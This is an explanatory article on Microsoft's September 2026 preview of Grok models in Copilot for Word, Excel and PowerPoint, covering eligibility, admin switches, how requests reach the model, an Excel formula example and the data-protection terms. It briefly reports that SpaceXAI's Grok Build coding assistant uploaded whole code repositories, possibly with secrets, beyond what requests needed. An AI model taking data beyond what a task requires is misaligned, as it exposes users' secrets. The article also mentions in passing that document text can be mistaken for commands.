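# Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot: the September 2026 rollout in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

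## What did Microsoft announce in September 2026?

Grok is the name of both a family of AI models and a chatbot from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 12 September 2026, Microsoft began a preview that lets some customers use Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint through its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot already offered models from SpaceXAI's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. The preview is narrower than most headlines suggested because Microsoft uses a few terms in a particular sense.

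### The model and the product that calls it

A model is a trained system that takes in text, and often images or tables, and produces text in reply. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Grok are all families of models, each with several versions. On its own, a model has no access to anyone's spreadsheet. A product such as Copilot provides the text box in Excel, the permission to open the file, the instructions sent with the user's request, and the step that turns the reply into changed cells or a new slide. Microsoft can therefore change the model behind Copilot without changing the interface.

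Microsoft (2025) used the word "powered" for this relationship when it first brought Anthropic's models into Copilot in September 2025. From then on, Researcher, a Copilot tool that compiles long reports from the web and a company's emails, chats, meetings and files, could run on either OpenAI's reasoning models or Claude Opus 4.1. Researcher can also draft a report with one model and then use another to improve its completeness and structure, according to Microsoft's *Copilot subprocessor overview*, a page about the outside AI companies whose models Copilot uses.

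The distinction matters more for Grok than for most models because many people know it only as the irreverent chatbot on Musk's social network X. According to Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*, users should not expect that tone in Office, since Microsoft applies its own instructions and guardrails on top of whichever model the user picks.

### What Copilot is and what it costs

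Microsoft 365 Copilot ("Copilot" below) is Microsoft's paid AI assistant for work. It drafts and summarises text, analyses data and automates routine tasks in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and other apps. With annual billing, large organisations typically pay around $30 per user per month and smaller ones $18 to $21, according to TechTarget's *How does Microsoft 365 Copilot pricing and licensing work?*. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the price of some Microsoft 365 plans but kept Copilot Business, the small-business edition, at $21.

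That edition is for firms with up to 300 seats per tenant (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). A tenant is one organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment, including its users, files and settings, which its administrators control. Millward also described a billing change that took effect on 2 November. For new purchases of Copilot Business, the subscription covers "everyday" AI work, while longer and more complex jobs can use credits that Microsoft bills separately.

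On 1 December, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to have a Microsoft 365 subscription before they could add Copilot. *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026), which announced the change, also says that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Copilot. That figure doesn't show how many of their employees have a licence, or how many could open the Grok preview.

### The Frontier program

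Microsoft releases new Copilot features in stages. Most organisations are on standard release, the default, and receive a feature when Microsoft considers it finished. Organisations with more complicated systems can choose deferred release and wait longer. The Frontier program is for customers who want features early. Microsoft describes these features as "experimental and emerging" and asks participants for feedback in return.

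According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, the Frontier program is opt-in and managed separately for each tenant. The default setting is "No access", which an administrator can change to all users or specific users. Those users also need a Copilot licence to see Frontier features. Microsoft warns that the features are previews and may change.

People with a Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscription can also use Frontier features, according to *howto get started with the frontier copilot early access program* (Shintaku, 2026). Kurt Shintaku's blog is headed "Microsoft California – Public Sector", and he uses "we" when he writes about Microsoft's plans. Home subscribers' access to Frontier probably explains why press reports disagreed about who was eligible for Grok.

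### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the company behind Grok as xAI in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026, and the AI business later adopted the name SpaceXAI. Microsoft's documentation adopted the new name after some delay. *More choice, more flexibility*, Microsoft's February 2026 announcement of Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio (a tool companies use to build their own AI agents), still uses the name "xAI". Microsoft's overview of outside AI companies also linked to a help page called "Connect to xAI's models", but by September Shintaku was citing a help page titled "Connect to SpaceXAI models". The new name had already appeared on 23 July in Hale's (2026) headline, *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*.

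Much of the coverage of the September announcement still used the company's old name. Windows Central wrote "xAI" throughout, and *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026), a short article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, used both the old and new names.

### Saturday 12 September

Microsoft first announced the rollout publicly on X, through its official Microsoft 365 account. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then shared the post and added, "More model choice coming to Copilot. Welcome Grok!" (Punto Informatico, *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori*). Elon Musk replied to Nadella, "Grok available in Microsoft Copilot" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot*).

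The link to each X post contains a number that encodes when it was posted, so the links in these two articles give a fairly exact timeline. The Microsoft 365 account posted at about 8:10 a.m. Pacific time, Nadella at 8:27 and Musk at 9:24.

Musk said in a second message that his Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations would be "10 times better" with Grok. Mullick reports no test or measure behind the number. The claim is a prediction about Musk's own files, and it is probably a seller's boast. Judging whether Grok does office work well requires benchmarks and trials.

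Microsoft gave the details in a Copilot blog post published the same day, "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok". Most readers have learned of its content through a few other accounts. *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Quintet, 2026) is the fullest same-day paraphrase, and The News International also stayed close to the post. Two days later, Shintaku (2026) published a summary from inside the company, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*, and Windows Central published an article that quotes one sentence of the post, on the "multi-model strategy" behind the decision.

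These accounts agree on nearly everything. Microsoft was adding Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as a preview for Frontier customers, and wanted to learn how customers use the models in ordinary work. It had listed SpaceXAI as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its contract terms. An organisation's administrator has to turn Grok on, and customers in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom could not join the preview. Microsoft also told customers that it puts models through testing, safety validation and a "Responsible AI" review before offering them. Neither Quintet nor The News International describes those tests for Grok or gives a result.

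The news agencies, by contrast, put the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of women and minors ahead of any detail about Office. The Spanish agency EFE mentioned it in the second sentence of its report, which ran in El Día's *Microsoft integra la IA Grok de Elon Musk en Copilot* (2026) and at greater length in La Capital's *Microsoft incorpora los modelos de inteligencia artificial Grok a Copilot* (2026). The Portuguese agency Lusa did the same in RTP's *Microsoft incorpora modelos de inteligência artificial Grok no Copilot* (2026). From the first day, these reports presented the announcement to readers in Santo Domingo and Lisbon as a story about Microsoft's choice of partner.

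### How much Microsoft promised

Microsoft committed to a preview in Word, Excel and PowerPoint but to very little beyond that. Accounts of what comes next differ slightly. Windows Central wrote that general support is "expected to roll out in the future". Shintaku wrote of an "intent" to make the models available more broadly as Microsoft studies how customers use them. Quintet and The News International reported only that Microsoft would weigh feedback, usage and "product fit" before any expansion, and Quintet's wording leaves open whether Microsoft will expand the preview.

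Part of the disagreement may come from running two questions together. One is whether Grok in the three apps will leave the Frontier program and reach ordinary Copilot customers. The other is whether Grok will spread to further parts of Copilot, such as the general chat window. The evaluation that Quintet and The News International describe is about the second, and Shintaku, too, lists chat as "pending evaluation". On the first, Windows Central's sentence is the most definite statement there is, and it comes without a date or a quotation from Microsoft. I

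t is safer to treat it as a reporter's expectation than as a commitment.

Microsoft also did not say which version of Grok it was using. Punto Informatico wrote that it was most likely Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI had announced a little over a month earlier, but noted that nobody had confirmed this. The timing supports this guess, because Grok 4.7 was not yet public when the preview opened. Musk had planned to release it that same week, but on 11 September he postponed it because, in words quoted by Quintet, it "needs a few more days to cook". Without a version number, customers who look up Grok's score on a test of spreadsheet work cannot be sure which version's score applies, or whether Microsoft has since moved to a newer one.

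None of the accounts of the announcement mentions what Microsoft pays SpaceXAI, how long the arrangement runs or whether either side gave the other exclusive rights. They also don't mention a surcharge for customers who choose Grok. Shintaku says Grok requires the ordinary Copilot licence.

### Two misreadings

Microsoft added Grok alongside Copilot's existing models, though some readers took "Microsoft adds Grok" to mean that it had replaced one of them. The picture in Quintet's article shows the model picker, the menu where users choose a model, with four entries: Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok. Auto leaves the choice to Copilot, and users can keep working with GPT or Claude without ever using Grok. Other parts of Copilot still depend on a particular supplier. Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across several apps, works only if the administrator has turned on Anthropic's models.

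Few people who use Office could have found Grok in it on 12 September. A user needed a Copilot licence, a place in the Frontier program, an administrator who had switched Grok on, and an employer outside the excluded parts of Europe. Mullick remarked that the move puts Grok inside applications that businesses, students and professionals use daily. That is true of the applications, but few of those people met all four conditions. Shintaku said that people who do not know what the Frontier program is are "not going to see these models".

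Punto Informatico reported that the rollout began with consumer accounts in the Frontier program, whereas Quintet wrote of "some business users". The need for a Copilot licence and an administrator's approval fits organisations far better than households. The Italian report may be based on the fact that home subscribers can join the Frontier program, but joining does not give them every feature in it.

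The preview is also easy to confuse with earlier ways to use Grok with Microsoft's software. Hale reported that SpaceXAI had released its own Grok plug-in for Excel in July. Developers could already use Grok through Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for building AI applications. Shintaku warned readers about the Copilot Studio instructions because that older arrangement did not place Grok under Microsoft's contract terms. An employee who says "we have Grok in Excel" could mean the plug-in or the Copilot preview, and the legal position of the company's data would differ between the two.

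Microsoft most recently described Copilot on 1 December, when it widened the product's sale. It advertised "models from leading labs like OpenAI and Anthropic", without naming SpaceXAI in that phrase. This is weak evidence that Grok is still a preview for a minority of customers, because the word "like" means the list may be incomplete.

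## What happens when a user picks Grok in Word, Excel or PowerPoint?

Choosing Grok changes only the model that interprets the request and drafts the reply. Copilot still gathers the material, adds Microsoft's instructions, checks the reply and edits the file. Microsoft describes this sequence in technical pages about OpenAI's models and, in places, Anthropic's. Public information on Grok in Copilot covers little more than the menu, the three apps and the administrator's switch, so most of the detail for Grok is inferred from how Copilot works with GPT and Claude.

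Suppose a sales manager has an Excel workbook open with two quarters of sales and wants to know how fast each region grew.

### Choosing a model

The manager opens the Copilot pane beside the sheet and looks for the model picker. In PowerPoint, the picker is in the pane's top-right corner and starts on Auto, Microsoft (2026) told administrators in April. In Excel, the options may be inside a settings menu, according to Microsoft's help page on editing workbooks. Anderson (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold*, shows the September version of the picker with Auto selected and the cursor pointing at Grok.

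That picture shows model families without their versions, which change quickly. In March, users could choose GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Auto, according to Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)*. In September alone, Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Copilot. A colleague who repeats the manager's request a month later could get a different answer from the same menu entry.

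Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how Auto chooses a model, or whether it sends requests to Grok once an administrator has switched Grok on. Users who want Grok can select it by name, and those who want to avoid it can select GPT or Claude. Copilot displays an indicator when it is using Claude, according to Microsoft's *Connect to AI subprocessor*. A similar indicator for Grok would show users whether Auto had chosen it, but that page covers only Anthropic.

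Copilot may not use Grok for every step, even when a user selects it. When a request is ambiguous, Copilot may use a language model to fill in details before it answers, according to Microsoft's transparency note, which describes how Copilot works and where it can fail. It is unclear whether Grok does this step when selected. Other AI models check requests and replies for harmful content. Microsoft almost certainly still handles those checks, since it has its own software for them.

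Where the user starts also matters. The separate Copilot app has "agents" that create new Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from a chat, and Microsoft says these use only Anthropic's models. In November, Microsoft released Office in Copilot, which builds the three apps into Copilot itself (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). It is unclear whether the Grok preview extends to that version, so Excel itself is the safer starting point for the manager.

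### What Copilot sends to Grok

The manager types, "Add a column showing each region's growth since last quarter." The request goes first to the orchestrator, the Microsoft software that coordinates the other steps. Copilot then looks for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It can use text from the user's files and find emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a customer's Microsoft 365 data. According to Microsoft's architecture page, Copilot can reach only what the user already has permission to open, so the protection depends on how carefully the employer sets permissions. If a company has shared its salary file with all staff, Copilot can use the file to answer any of them.

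The data Copilot can use also depends on the app. In Word, it can pull in other files or emails that the user mentions, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*. In Excel, according to Microsoft's help page, it could edit only the open workbook and could not use other files, emails or company data. Microsoft has since advertised wider use of work data across all three apps, so that limit may be out of date. The manager's request needs only the open sheet.

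Grok probably cannot search the company's files itself. Microsoft says on its page about the Claude-based agents that it performs all the searches and shares only the relevant context with the model. Grok is likely to work the same way, because Copilot runs the search and the permission checks. Grok would then receive the request, the column headings and some or all of the rows. SpaceXAI handles that text as Microsoft's subprocessor.

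Web searches probably work the same way. Copilot uses Microsoft's Bing for them, so a figure that Grok quotes in a Word draft should come from Bing's results or the model's training. There is no sign that Copilot gives Grok a live feed of posts from X.

Before anything reaches the model, the orchestrator also adds a system prompt, a set of rules that the user never sees (Connell, *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*). Microsoft's general Copilot documentation calls this step "metaprompting", but Microsoft has not released the system prompt it uses with Grok.

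### From the reply to the edited file

Grok may reply with an ordinary paragraph or a plan of edits. Here the plan would probably be to write a heading in the next free column, put a formula under it, copy the formula down and format the results as percentages.

A model cannot click on cells, so Copilot has to turn the plan into commands. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes how an earlier version did this. Microsoft added a set of permitted commands, written in a small language made for Office, to the prompt, and its software carried out the resulting actions in the app. Restricting the language is a useful safeguard because the model cannot trigger an action that has no command. Microsoft still lists "command generation" among the steps that follow the model's reply, but does not say whether Copilot uses the same language today.

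Copilot also filters the reply before it reaches the app. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, look for material such as violent or hateful content. If they flag something, Copilot can withhold the reply or steer the user to another topic. Copilot also runs security, privacy and compliance checks. None of these replaces checking the work, since a growth formula that divides by the wrong column would probably pass.

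How well the filters work with Grok is less clear. For earlier versions of Copilot, Microsoft had an AI system play the user in simulated conversations that could lead to harmful content. A language model then labelled the results, using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists. Microsoft's account of this testing begins with GPT-4 in 2022, and the company seems not to have published an equivalent for Grok, which could expose different weaknesses in the filters if it behaves differently from earlier models. Microsoft also concedes that AI services are "fallible and probabilistic", which makes it hard to block all inappropriate content.

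Copilot stores the exchange in the user's chat history. The orchestrator also logs it for audits and legal searches, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. That page is about Copilot's chat product, which uses the same orchestrator as the Office apps.

### How edits differ between the apps

Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced on 22 April that Copilot could now make changes itself. Copilot's early versions mostly answered questions and made suggestions because, according to Microsoft, the models of the time were not good enough to operate the apps. "Agentic" here means that Copilot carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Microsoft first called the feature Agent Mode, then renamed it "Edit with Copilot".

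Microsoft reported that in the preceding month, weekly attempts per user had risen by 67% in Excel, 52% in Word and 11% in PowerPoint. The share of ratings that were a thumbs-up rose by 65%, 21% and 25% respectively. These figures all predate Grok. They are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Microsoft gave no starting levels. A thumbs-up also shows only that the user liked the result, not that it was correct.

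In Word, Copilot can draft, rewrite, restructure and reformat a document in one go, using Word's styles. The user can judge the tone by reading, but checking the facts takes more work. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot sometimes adds information that was not in its sources, and these additions are hard to spot in a fluent paragraph.

In Excel, Copilot uses the program's own formulas, tables, charts and PivotTables, which stay editable, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. After Agent Mode's public preview began, Microsoft wrote that work in Excel needs to be "refreshable, auditable, and verifiable". A formula meets that standard, unlike a typed-in number, because anyone can open the cell and see the calculation. Agent Mode can also repair broken formulas and build what-if models, as Windows Central's *Excel's new Agent Mode can fix your broken formulas* describes.

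My Online Training Hub's *How to Use Excel Copilot Agent Mode to Build Financial Models* found that, at least during the preview, Copilot could make only basic charts and could not use Power Query, Excel's tool for cleaning data, or Power Pivot, its tool for linking large tables. Those limits came from Copilot's connection to Excel, so choosing a different model would not have removed them.

In PowerPoint, Copilot has to get the layout right as well as the words. It can put new information into an existing deck while keeping the company's fonts, colours and template. Mistakes such as text running off a slide are often easy to see, but an old figure left on slide 14 after Copilot updates slide 3 is harder to spot.

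Copilot changes the open workbook directly, and Microsoft advises care with sensitive or shared files. The user can undo the changes or go back to an earlier version. Copilot can now edit files stored only on the user's computer, which Office's online version history does not cover, so it is sensible to save a copy first. Besides "edit", Excel has "plan" and "chat" modes. All three work on Windows, Mac and the web, while phones and tablets have had fewer modes, according to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*.

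### A worked example in Excel

The manager's sheet has regions in column A, second-quarter sales in column B and third-quarter sales in column C. Copilot should add column D.

| Region | Q2 sales | Q3 sales | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 120,000 | 138,000 | 15% |
| South | 80,000 | 76,000 | −5% |
| East | 50,000 | 65,000 | 30% |
| West | 150,000 | 153,000 | 2% |
| Total | 400,000 | 432,000 | 8% |

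Growth is the change in sales divided by the earlier figure. With North in row 2, cell D2 should contain:

`=(C2-B2)/B2`

For North, that is 18,000 divided by 120,000, or 0.15, which Excel displays as 15%. Copilot should copy the formula down to row 6, and Excel will adjust the row numbers. This example is invented, not a recorded answer from Grok, but any competent model should produce the same formula.

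Excel does the arithmetic here. The model has to interpret the manager's request and write the right formula, and errors are likely in both steps. One common mistake is to calculate the company's total growth by averaging the four regional percentages. This gives 10.5%, which looks reasonable in a report but overstates the actual growth of 8%, because East's 30% rise started from a small base.

To check the result, the manager can click on D2 and read the formula. If the cell contains only 0.15, Copilot has typed in a value that won't update when someone corrects the sales figures. As a quick test, the manager can change C2 to 144,000, which should raise North's growth to 20%. The manager should then undo the change, work out one other row by hand and check the total separately.

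The word "growth" is slightly ambiguous, because in a quarterly report it often means growth since the same quarter a year earlier, which this sheet cannot show. The manager avoided the problem by writing "since last quarter", but a shorter request would have left the comparison period unclear. A region that opened in the third quarter would cause a divide-by-zero error, because its earlier sales are zero. Some models wrap the formula in `IFERROR` to hide the error message. This makes the sheet tidier, but it can also hide a real mistake, such as a sales figure that someone entered as text.

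If the sheet instead had one row per sale, a PivotTable would be the natural tool, with regions in rows, quarters in columns and total sales in each cell. The manager should then check that the table covers every row of data and sums the amounts rather than counting the sales. A PivotTable may also need refreshing after the data changes, whereas an ordinary formula normally updates by itself.

### Why Grok should sound different from the chatbot on X

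Grok follows Microsoft's instructions in Copilot, instead of the SpaceXAI instructions it follows on X. Anderson writes that Microsoft "stresses" that its system prompts and guardrails will remove Grok's irreverent tone, and Windows Central made the same prediction in its own words. The fuller accounts of the announcement, by Quintet and Shintaku, contain no such statement. The prediction is very plausible, but is safer to treat as the reporters' expectation than as a promise from Microsoft.

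A system prompt is text that the model processes along with the user's request. It can set the tone, length and format of a reply, and it can include instructions to decline certain subjects. Microsoft gives the example "communicate in the user's language of choice". Current models can easily follow an instruction to write plainly and leave out jokes.

The prompt doesn't change the model, whose abilities and habits come from training, so an instruction to check a formula can't give Grok a skill it lacks. For example, in a message postponing Grok 4.7, which Quintet quotes, Musk said that the model still gave up too early on hard tasks and didn't check its work rigorously enough. He suspected that training had penalised long answers too heavily. SpaceXAI's decision to delay the model suggests that adding a line of instructions would not have been enough.

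Models also do not always follow instructions. Users can sometimes persuade a model to break its rules, and a document can contain text that the model mistakes for a command. A system prompt can easily make a Word draft polite, but it has less control over which facts the model selects or how it weighs a disputed question. A professional tone is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft has removed any slant Grok may have.

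### Can Grok make or alter pictures in Office?

Microsoft does not appear to have said what happens when a user picks Grok. The question matters because people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent.

Grok in Copilot appears to handle only text and edits. Accounts of the September announcement mention no image functions in the preview, and Copilot has other tools for pictures. Microsoft added OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 27 April 2026, and Copilot also offers image editing through Designer, Microsoft's own graphics app. Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026) describes the version of Grok introduced there in February as "text-only", but this is weaker evidence because it concerns an older version in a different product.

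If a user selects Grok in PowerPoint and asks for a picture of a warehouse, one of Copilot's existing image tools will most likely make it. Grok might write the description that the tool works from. Grok could also plan changes to the slide, such as moving a photograph or adding a chart, without generating an image.

Pictures made with Designer's editing features in Copilot carry content credentials, a record attached to the file that helps people identify AI-made or AI-edited images. The record doesn't prevent anyone from making a harmful picture. Keeping Grok's image generator out of Office wouldn't prevent every kind of sexual abuse either, since a text model can still write sexual material about a real person. Copilot relies on its system prompt and filters to prevent this.

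## Who can switch Grok on, and where does the data go?

Four conditions must hold before an employee can use Grok in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, going by the accounts of Shintaku and Quintet:

1. The employee has a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.
2. The employee is in the Frontier program, which an administrator has to open to staff.
3. The organisation is outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.
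4. An administrator has turned on SpaceXAI as a provider. Microsoft leaves that setting off by default.

The same person has to meet all four conditions. If an administrator opens the Frontier program only to the finance team and SpaceXAI only to the marketing team, nobody gets Grok.

Even then, Grok may not appear at once. Quickenden wrote in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (2026) that Microsoft was releasing it in phases, and he expected the United States to come first. The list of excluded regions implies that customers in Canada, Japan or Australia are eligible, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a list of countries where Grok works. Microsoft excluded "customers" in Europe, so an organisation's location probably matters more than an employee's. An American on a business trip to Paris may well keep access. It is less clear who would have access at a company whose Chicago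 and Dublin offices share one tenant.

### Can home subscribers get Grok?

Home subscribers can join the Frontier program, as Shintaku wrote that enrolment could be "by the user or the organization", but they almost certainly can't get Grok. It also needs an administrator's approval, and a household has no administrator. Microsoft could give home users another way to get Grok, but no description of the preview mentions one.

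A self-employed accountant who buys Copilot Business is probably better placed, because she administers her own tenant and can approve SpaceXAI herself.

### The administrator's switch

Microsoft's help page on SpaceXAI covers only Copilot Studio, but Shintaku wrote that Grok in Office has the same type of switch as Claude. Microsoft's early 2026 instructions for Claude are therefore the best available guide. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, the administrator opens Copilot, then Settings, then the "Data access" page, and selects "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". SpaceXAI should appear in that list. The steps for turning Claude off start from the "User access" page instead, so administrators may need to check both pages.

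Only a global administrator can change the setting for Claude. This role has the widest powers in a tenant, and few people in a large organisation hold it. A head of sales who wants Grok would have to ask the IT department.

The "Data access" page has also had a second list, "AI providers for other large language models", which looks similar but has very different legal effects. Microsoft used it for Claude when Anthropic still supplied the model under its own contract, and administrators had to accept Anthropic's terms before they could select "Allow provider". *Copilot*, a German-language article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, notes that in Anthropic's case one tick in the admin center can change whose contract covers the data.

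Quintet described the September setting as separate, so an organisation that allowed xAI for Copilot Studio in the spring hasn't necessarily allowed Grok in Word.

Administrators can very probably limit Grok to certain groups. In February, Grok in Copilot Studio required a "tenant-wide" opt-in, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). In March, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they would soon be able to give specific users or groups access to an outside provider such as xAI. That change began to roll out in late April. Microsoft hasn't published instructions confirming that the new SpaceXAI setting offers the same choice, but it would be odd if Microsoft had removed it. Administrators can in any case limit the Frontier program to a few people.

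Turning SpaceXAI off should also stop Auto from choosing Grok.

### Will the switch stay off?

Microsoft has changed defaults like this one before. When it added OpenAI as an outside provider, it left the setting off on 9 July and planned to turn it on for eligible customers on 24 July, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). Administrators who didn't want this had to select "No users" first. Microsoft also plans to turn Claude on in Europe on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled the setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026).

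In both cases, leaving the setting alone is different from refusing. Microsoft has announced no such date for Grok and may never announce one. Still, an organisation that has decided against Grok would be wise to select "No users", if the menu has that option, rather than rely on the default.

### Three ways to supply a model

When an employee selects Grok, Copilot sends text from the document to whoever runs the model. Microsoft offers the AI models in its services under three arrangements, which differ in who runs the model and whose contract covers the data.

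| | Hosted by Microsoft | AI subprocessor | AI independent processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | Microsoft, on its Azure cloud | An outside company, on Microsoft's behalf | An outside company, on its own account |
| Whose contract applies? | Microsoft's | Microsoft's | The outside company's |
| Does data leave Microsoft? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examples | GPT on Azure | Claude; GPT run by OpenAI; Grok in Office | Mistral in Copilot Studio; Grok in Copilot Studio in February 2026 |

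"Microsoft's contract" here means the Product Terms, which set the general conditions for using its software and services, and the Data Protection Addendum, which sets out Microsoft's duties for customers' data. Microsoft calls the privacy and security commitments that come with Copilot at work "enterprise data protection".

In the example of the sales manager's workbook, the regional figures stay with Microsoft if Copilot uses a GPT model on Azure. If the manager picks Grok, the figures go to SpaceXAI, which must handle them under Microsoft's contract. If the manager's company had built its own agent with Grok in Copilot Studio in February, the figures would have gone to the same AI company, but under the AI company's own contract.

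The arrangement depends on who runs the model, not on who made it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has two arrangements in Copilot, because Microsoft runs it on Azure and OpenAI also runs it as a subprocessor. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own computers can now handle Copilot requests, although Azure remains the default. Customers can turn off the OpenAI setting and still use GPT on Azure.

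Grok in Office offers no such choice. Shintaku's list of Copilot's suppliers includes SpaceXAI only as a subprocessor. Microsoft sells access to Grok through Azure AI Foundry, so it might have been able to host Grok for Copilot itself, but it listed SpaceXAI as a subprocessor, which suggests that it didn't. A customer who wants Grok in Excel therefore has to let SpaceXAI handle the data. None of the accounts of the preview names the data centres SpaceXAI uses for this or the country they are in.

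### How Grok's terms changed in 2026

Grok first came to Copilot Studio in February 2026, with xAI as an independent processor. Microsoft told customers that their relationship with xAI would be "independent of Microsoft" and that xAI's Enterprise Terms of Service and Data Protection Addendum would apply. Microsoft has an addendum with the same name, so a claim that Grok is "covered by the Data Protection Addendum" is easy to misread unless it specifies which company's addendum it means.

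Customers give up a good deal under an independent processor. When Anthropic supplied Claude that way, Microsoft listed the commitments that didn't apply:

- the Product Terms and the data protection contract
- its promises about where data is kept
- its audit and compliance requirements
- its service level agreements, which set targets such as how often a service must be available
- the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI produces

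Microsoft's *Connect to Mistral's AI models* similarly warns that choosing a model from the French company Mistral means sharing data with Mistral, outside Microsoft's systems and customer agreements. Shintaku summed up the old terms for Grok as "use at your own risk".

In September, Microsoft added SpaceXAI to its list of subprocessors and put Grok in Office under its own contract with customers. It had done the same with Anthropic on 7 January. This makes things easier for customers' lawyers, who no longer need to review SpaceXAI's terms before trying Grok and can turn to Microsoft if something goes wrong with the data.

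After the change, SpaceXAI's computers still have to process the text, as xAI's did in February. A customer who distrusts the company itself, and not just its contract, therefore gains less from the change.

It is also unclear whether the new terms cover Grok in Copilot Studio. Shintaku wrote that Microsoft's commitments apply when customers use Grok "in this scenario", meaning the three Office apps, and described the Copilot Studio terms as separate. An organisation that uses Grok in both places is safer assuming that two sets of terms apply until Microsoft says otherwise.

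### Can SpaceXAI train on customers' files?

If Microsoft's usual rules apply, SpaceXAI is not allowed to use customers' documents to train Grok. Microsoft says subprocessors may use data only to provide the service it hired them for. For Claude, which also comes from a subprocessor, Microsoft explicitly says that nobody uses customer data to train generative AI foundation models. Shintaku, who works for Microsoft, wrote on his blog that the same privacy and security commitments cover Grok. A blog is not a contract, so a cautious customer would look for those commitments in the Product Terms.

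Microsoft also says it may use AI subprocessors for some internal work, such as troubleshooting and building product features. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI does any of this. Microsoft says it discloses these companies in its online list of subprocessors. Customers can subscribe to notices of changes to the list.

### How long does SpaceXAI keep the data?

It is harder to establish how long SpaceXAI keeps customers' prompts. In February, Microsoft said that customer data sent to Grok in Copilot Studio "is not retained", but none of the accounts of the September preview repeats that promise. Subprocessors face a limit on what they may do with data, but that limit doesn't settle whether SpaceXAI deletes a prompt at once or keeps it for a month, for example to look for abuse.

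According to Cyberdine Systems, the admin center has a second category for Anthropic, in which the company becomes an independent processor and data can be kept for up to seven years. One supplier can therefore have two quite different retention rules in the same product. There is no sign of such a category for Grok, and it is reasonable to guess that the new terms are at least as strict as the old ones, but Anthropic's case is a reason to check.

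Deleting the data at SpaceXAI would not remove the copy in the user's Copilot history.

### Is the data secure with SpaceXAI?

Before a company can become a Microsoft subprocessor, it must pass an assessment under Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance program, which sets minimum requirements for suppliers that may handle data. It must also accept contractual duties and continued monitoring. Microsoft hasn't released its assessment of SpaceXAI, so customers have to trust that it was thorough.

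They have some reason to ask. In July, two months before the preview, a researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was sending whole code repositories (the complete folders of a software project) to Google cloud storage that the company controlled. Some may have contained passwords and access keys. The tool appeared to upload far more than it needed to answer a request, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI said it would delete the data.

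The same failure is unlikely in Copilot, because Microsoft's software controls what is sent to Grok in Office, whereas Grok Build was SpaceXAI's own program and controlled its own uploads. But the incident also raised doubts about how carefully SpaceXAI looks after the data it receives, and Microsoft's control over what it sends doesn't resolve them. It is not known whether Microsoft considered the incident in its assessment.

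### Which commitments might not cover Grok?

Subprocessor status doesn't guarantee that every Microsoft commitment applies. Microsoft promised its usual protections for models that OpenAI runs, "except as otherwise disclosed" in its online documentation. The website ChangePilot also said that Microsoft's contract applies to OpenAI except where Microsoft has explicitly excluded something. OpenAI's exceptions don't automatically apply to SpaceXAI, which may have more or fewer. Microsoft has help pages about OpenAI and Anthropic as subprocessors, but it doesn't seem to have one for SpaceXAI.

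The clearest gaps on record concern Grok in Copilot Studio, as of June:

- Microsoft said that neither xAI's nor Anthropic's models had FedRAMP authorisation there. FedRAMP is the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services.
- It also said that the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the card industry's rules for protecting card data, was "not applicable" to these models.
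- Only tenants in the United States could use xAI's models.

The third limit has not carried over to Office in the same form, because Microsoft named only European exclusions in September, but the other two may have carried over. Until Microsoft says otherwise, it would be unwise to use Grok on a spreadsheet of card numbers, and a US agency that needs FedRAMP authorization should assume Grok doesn't have it.

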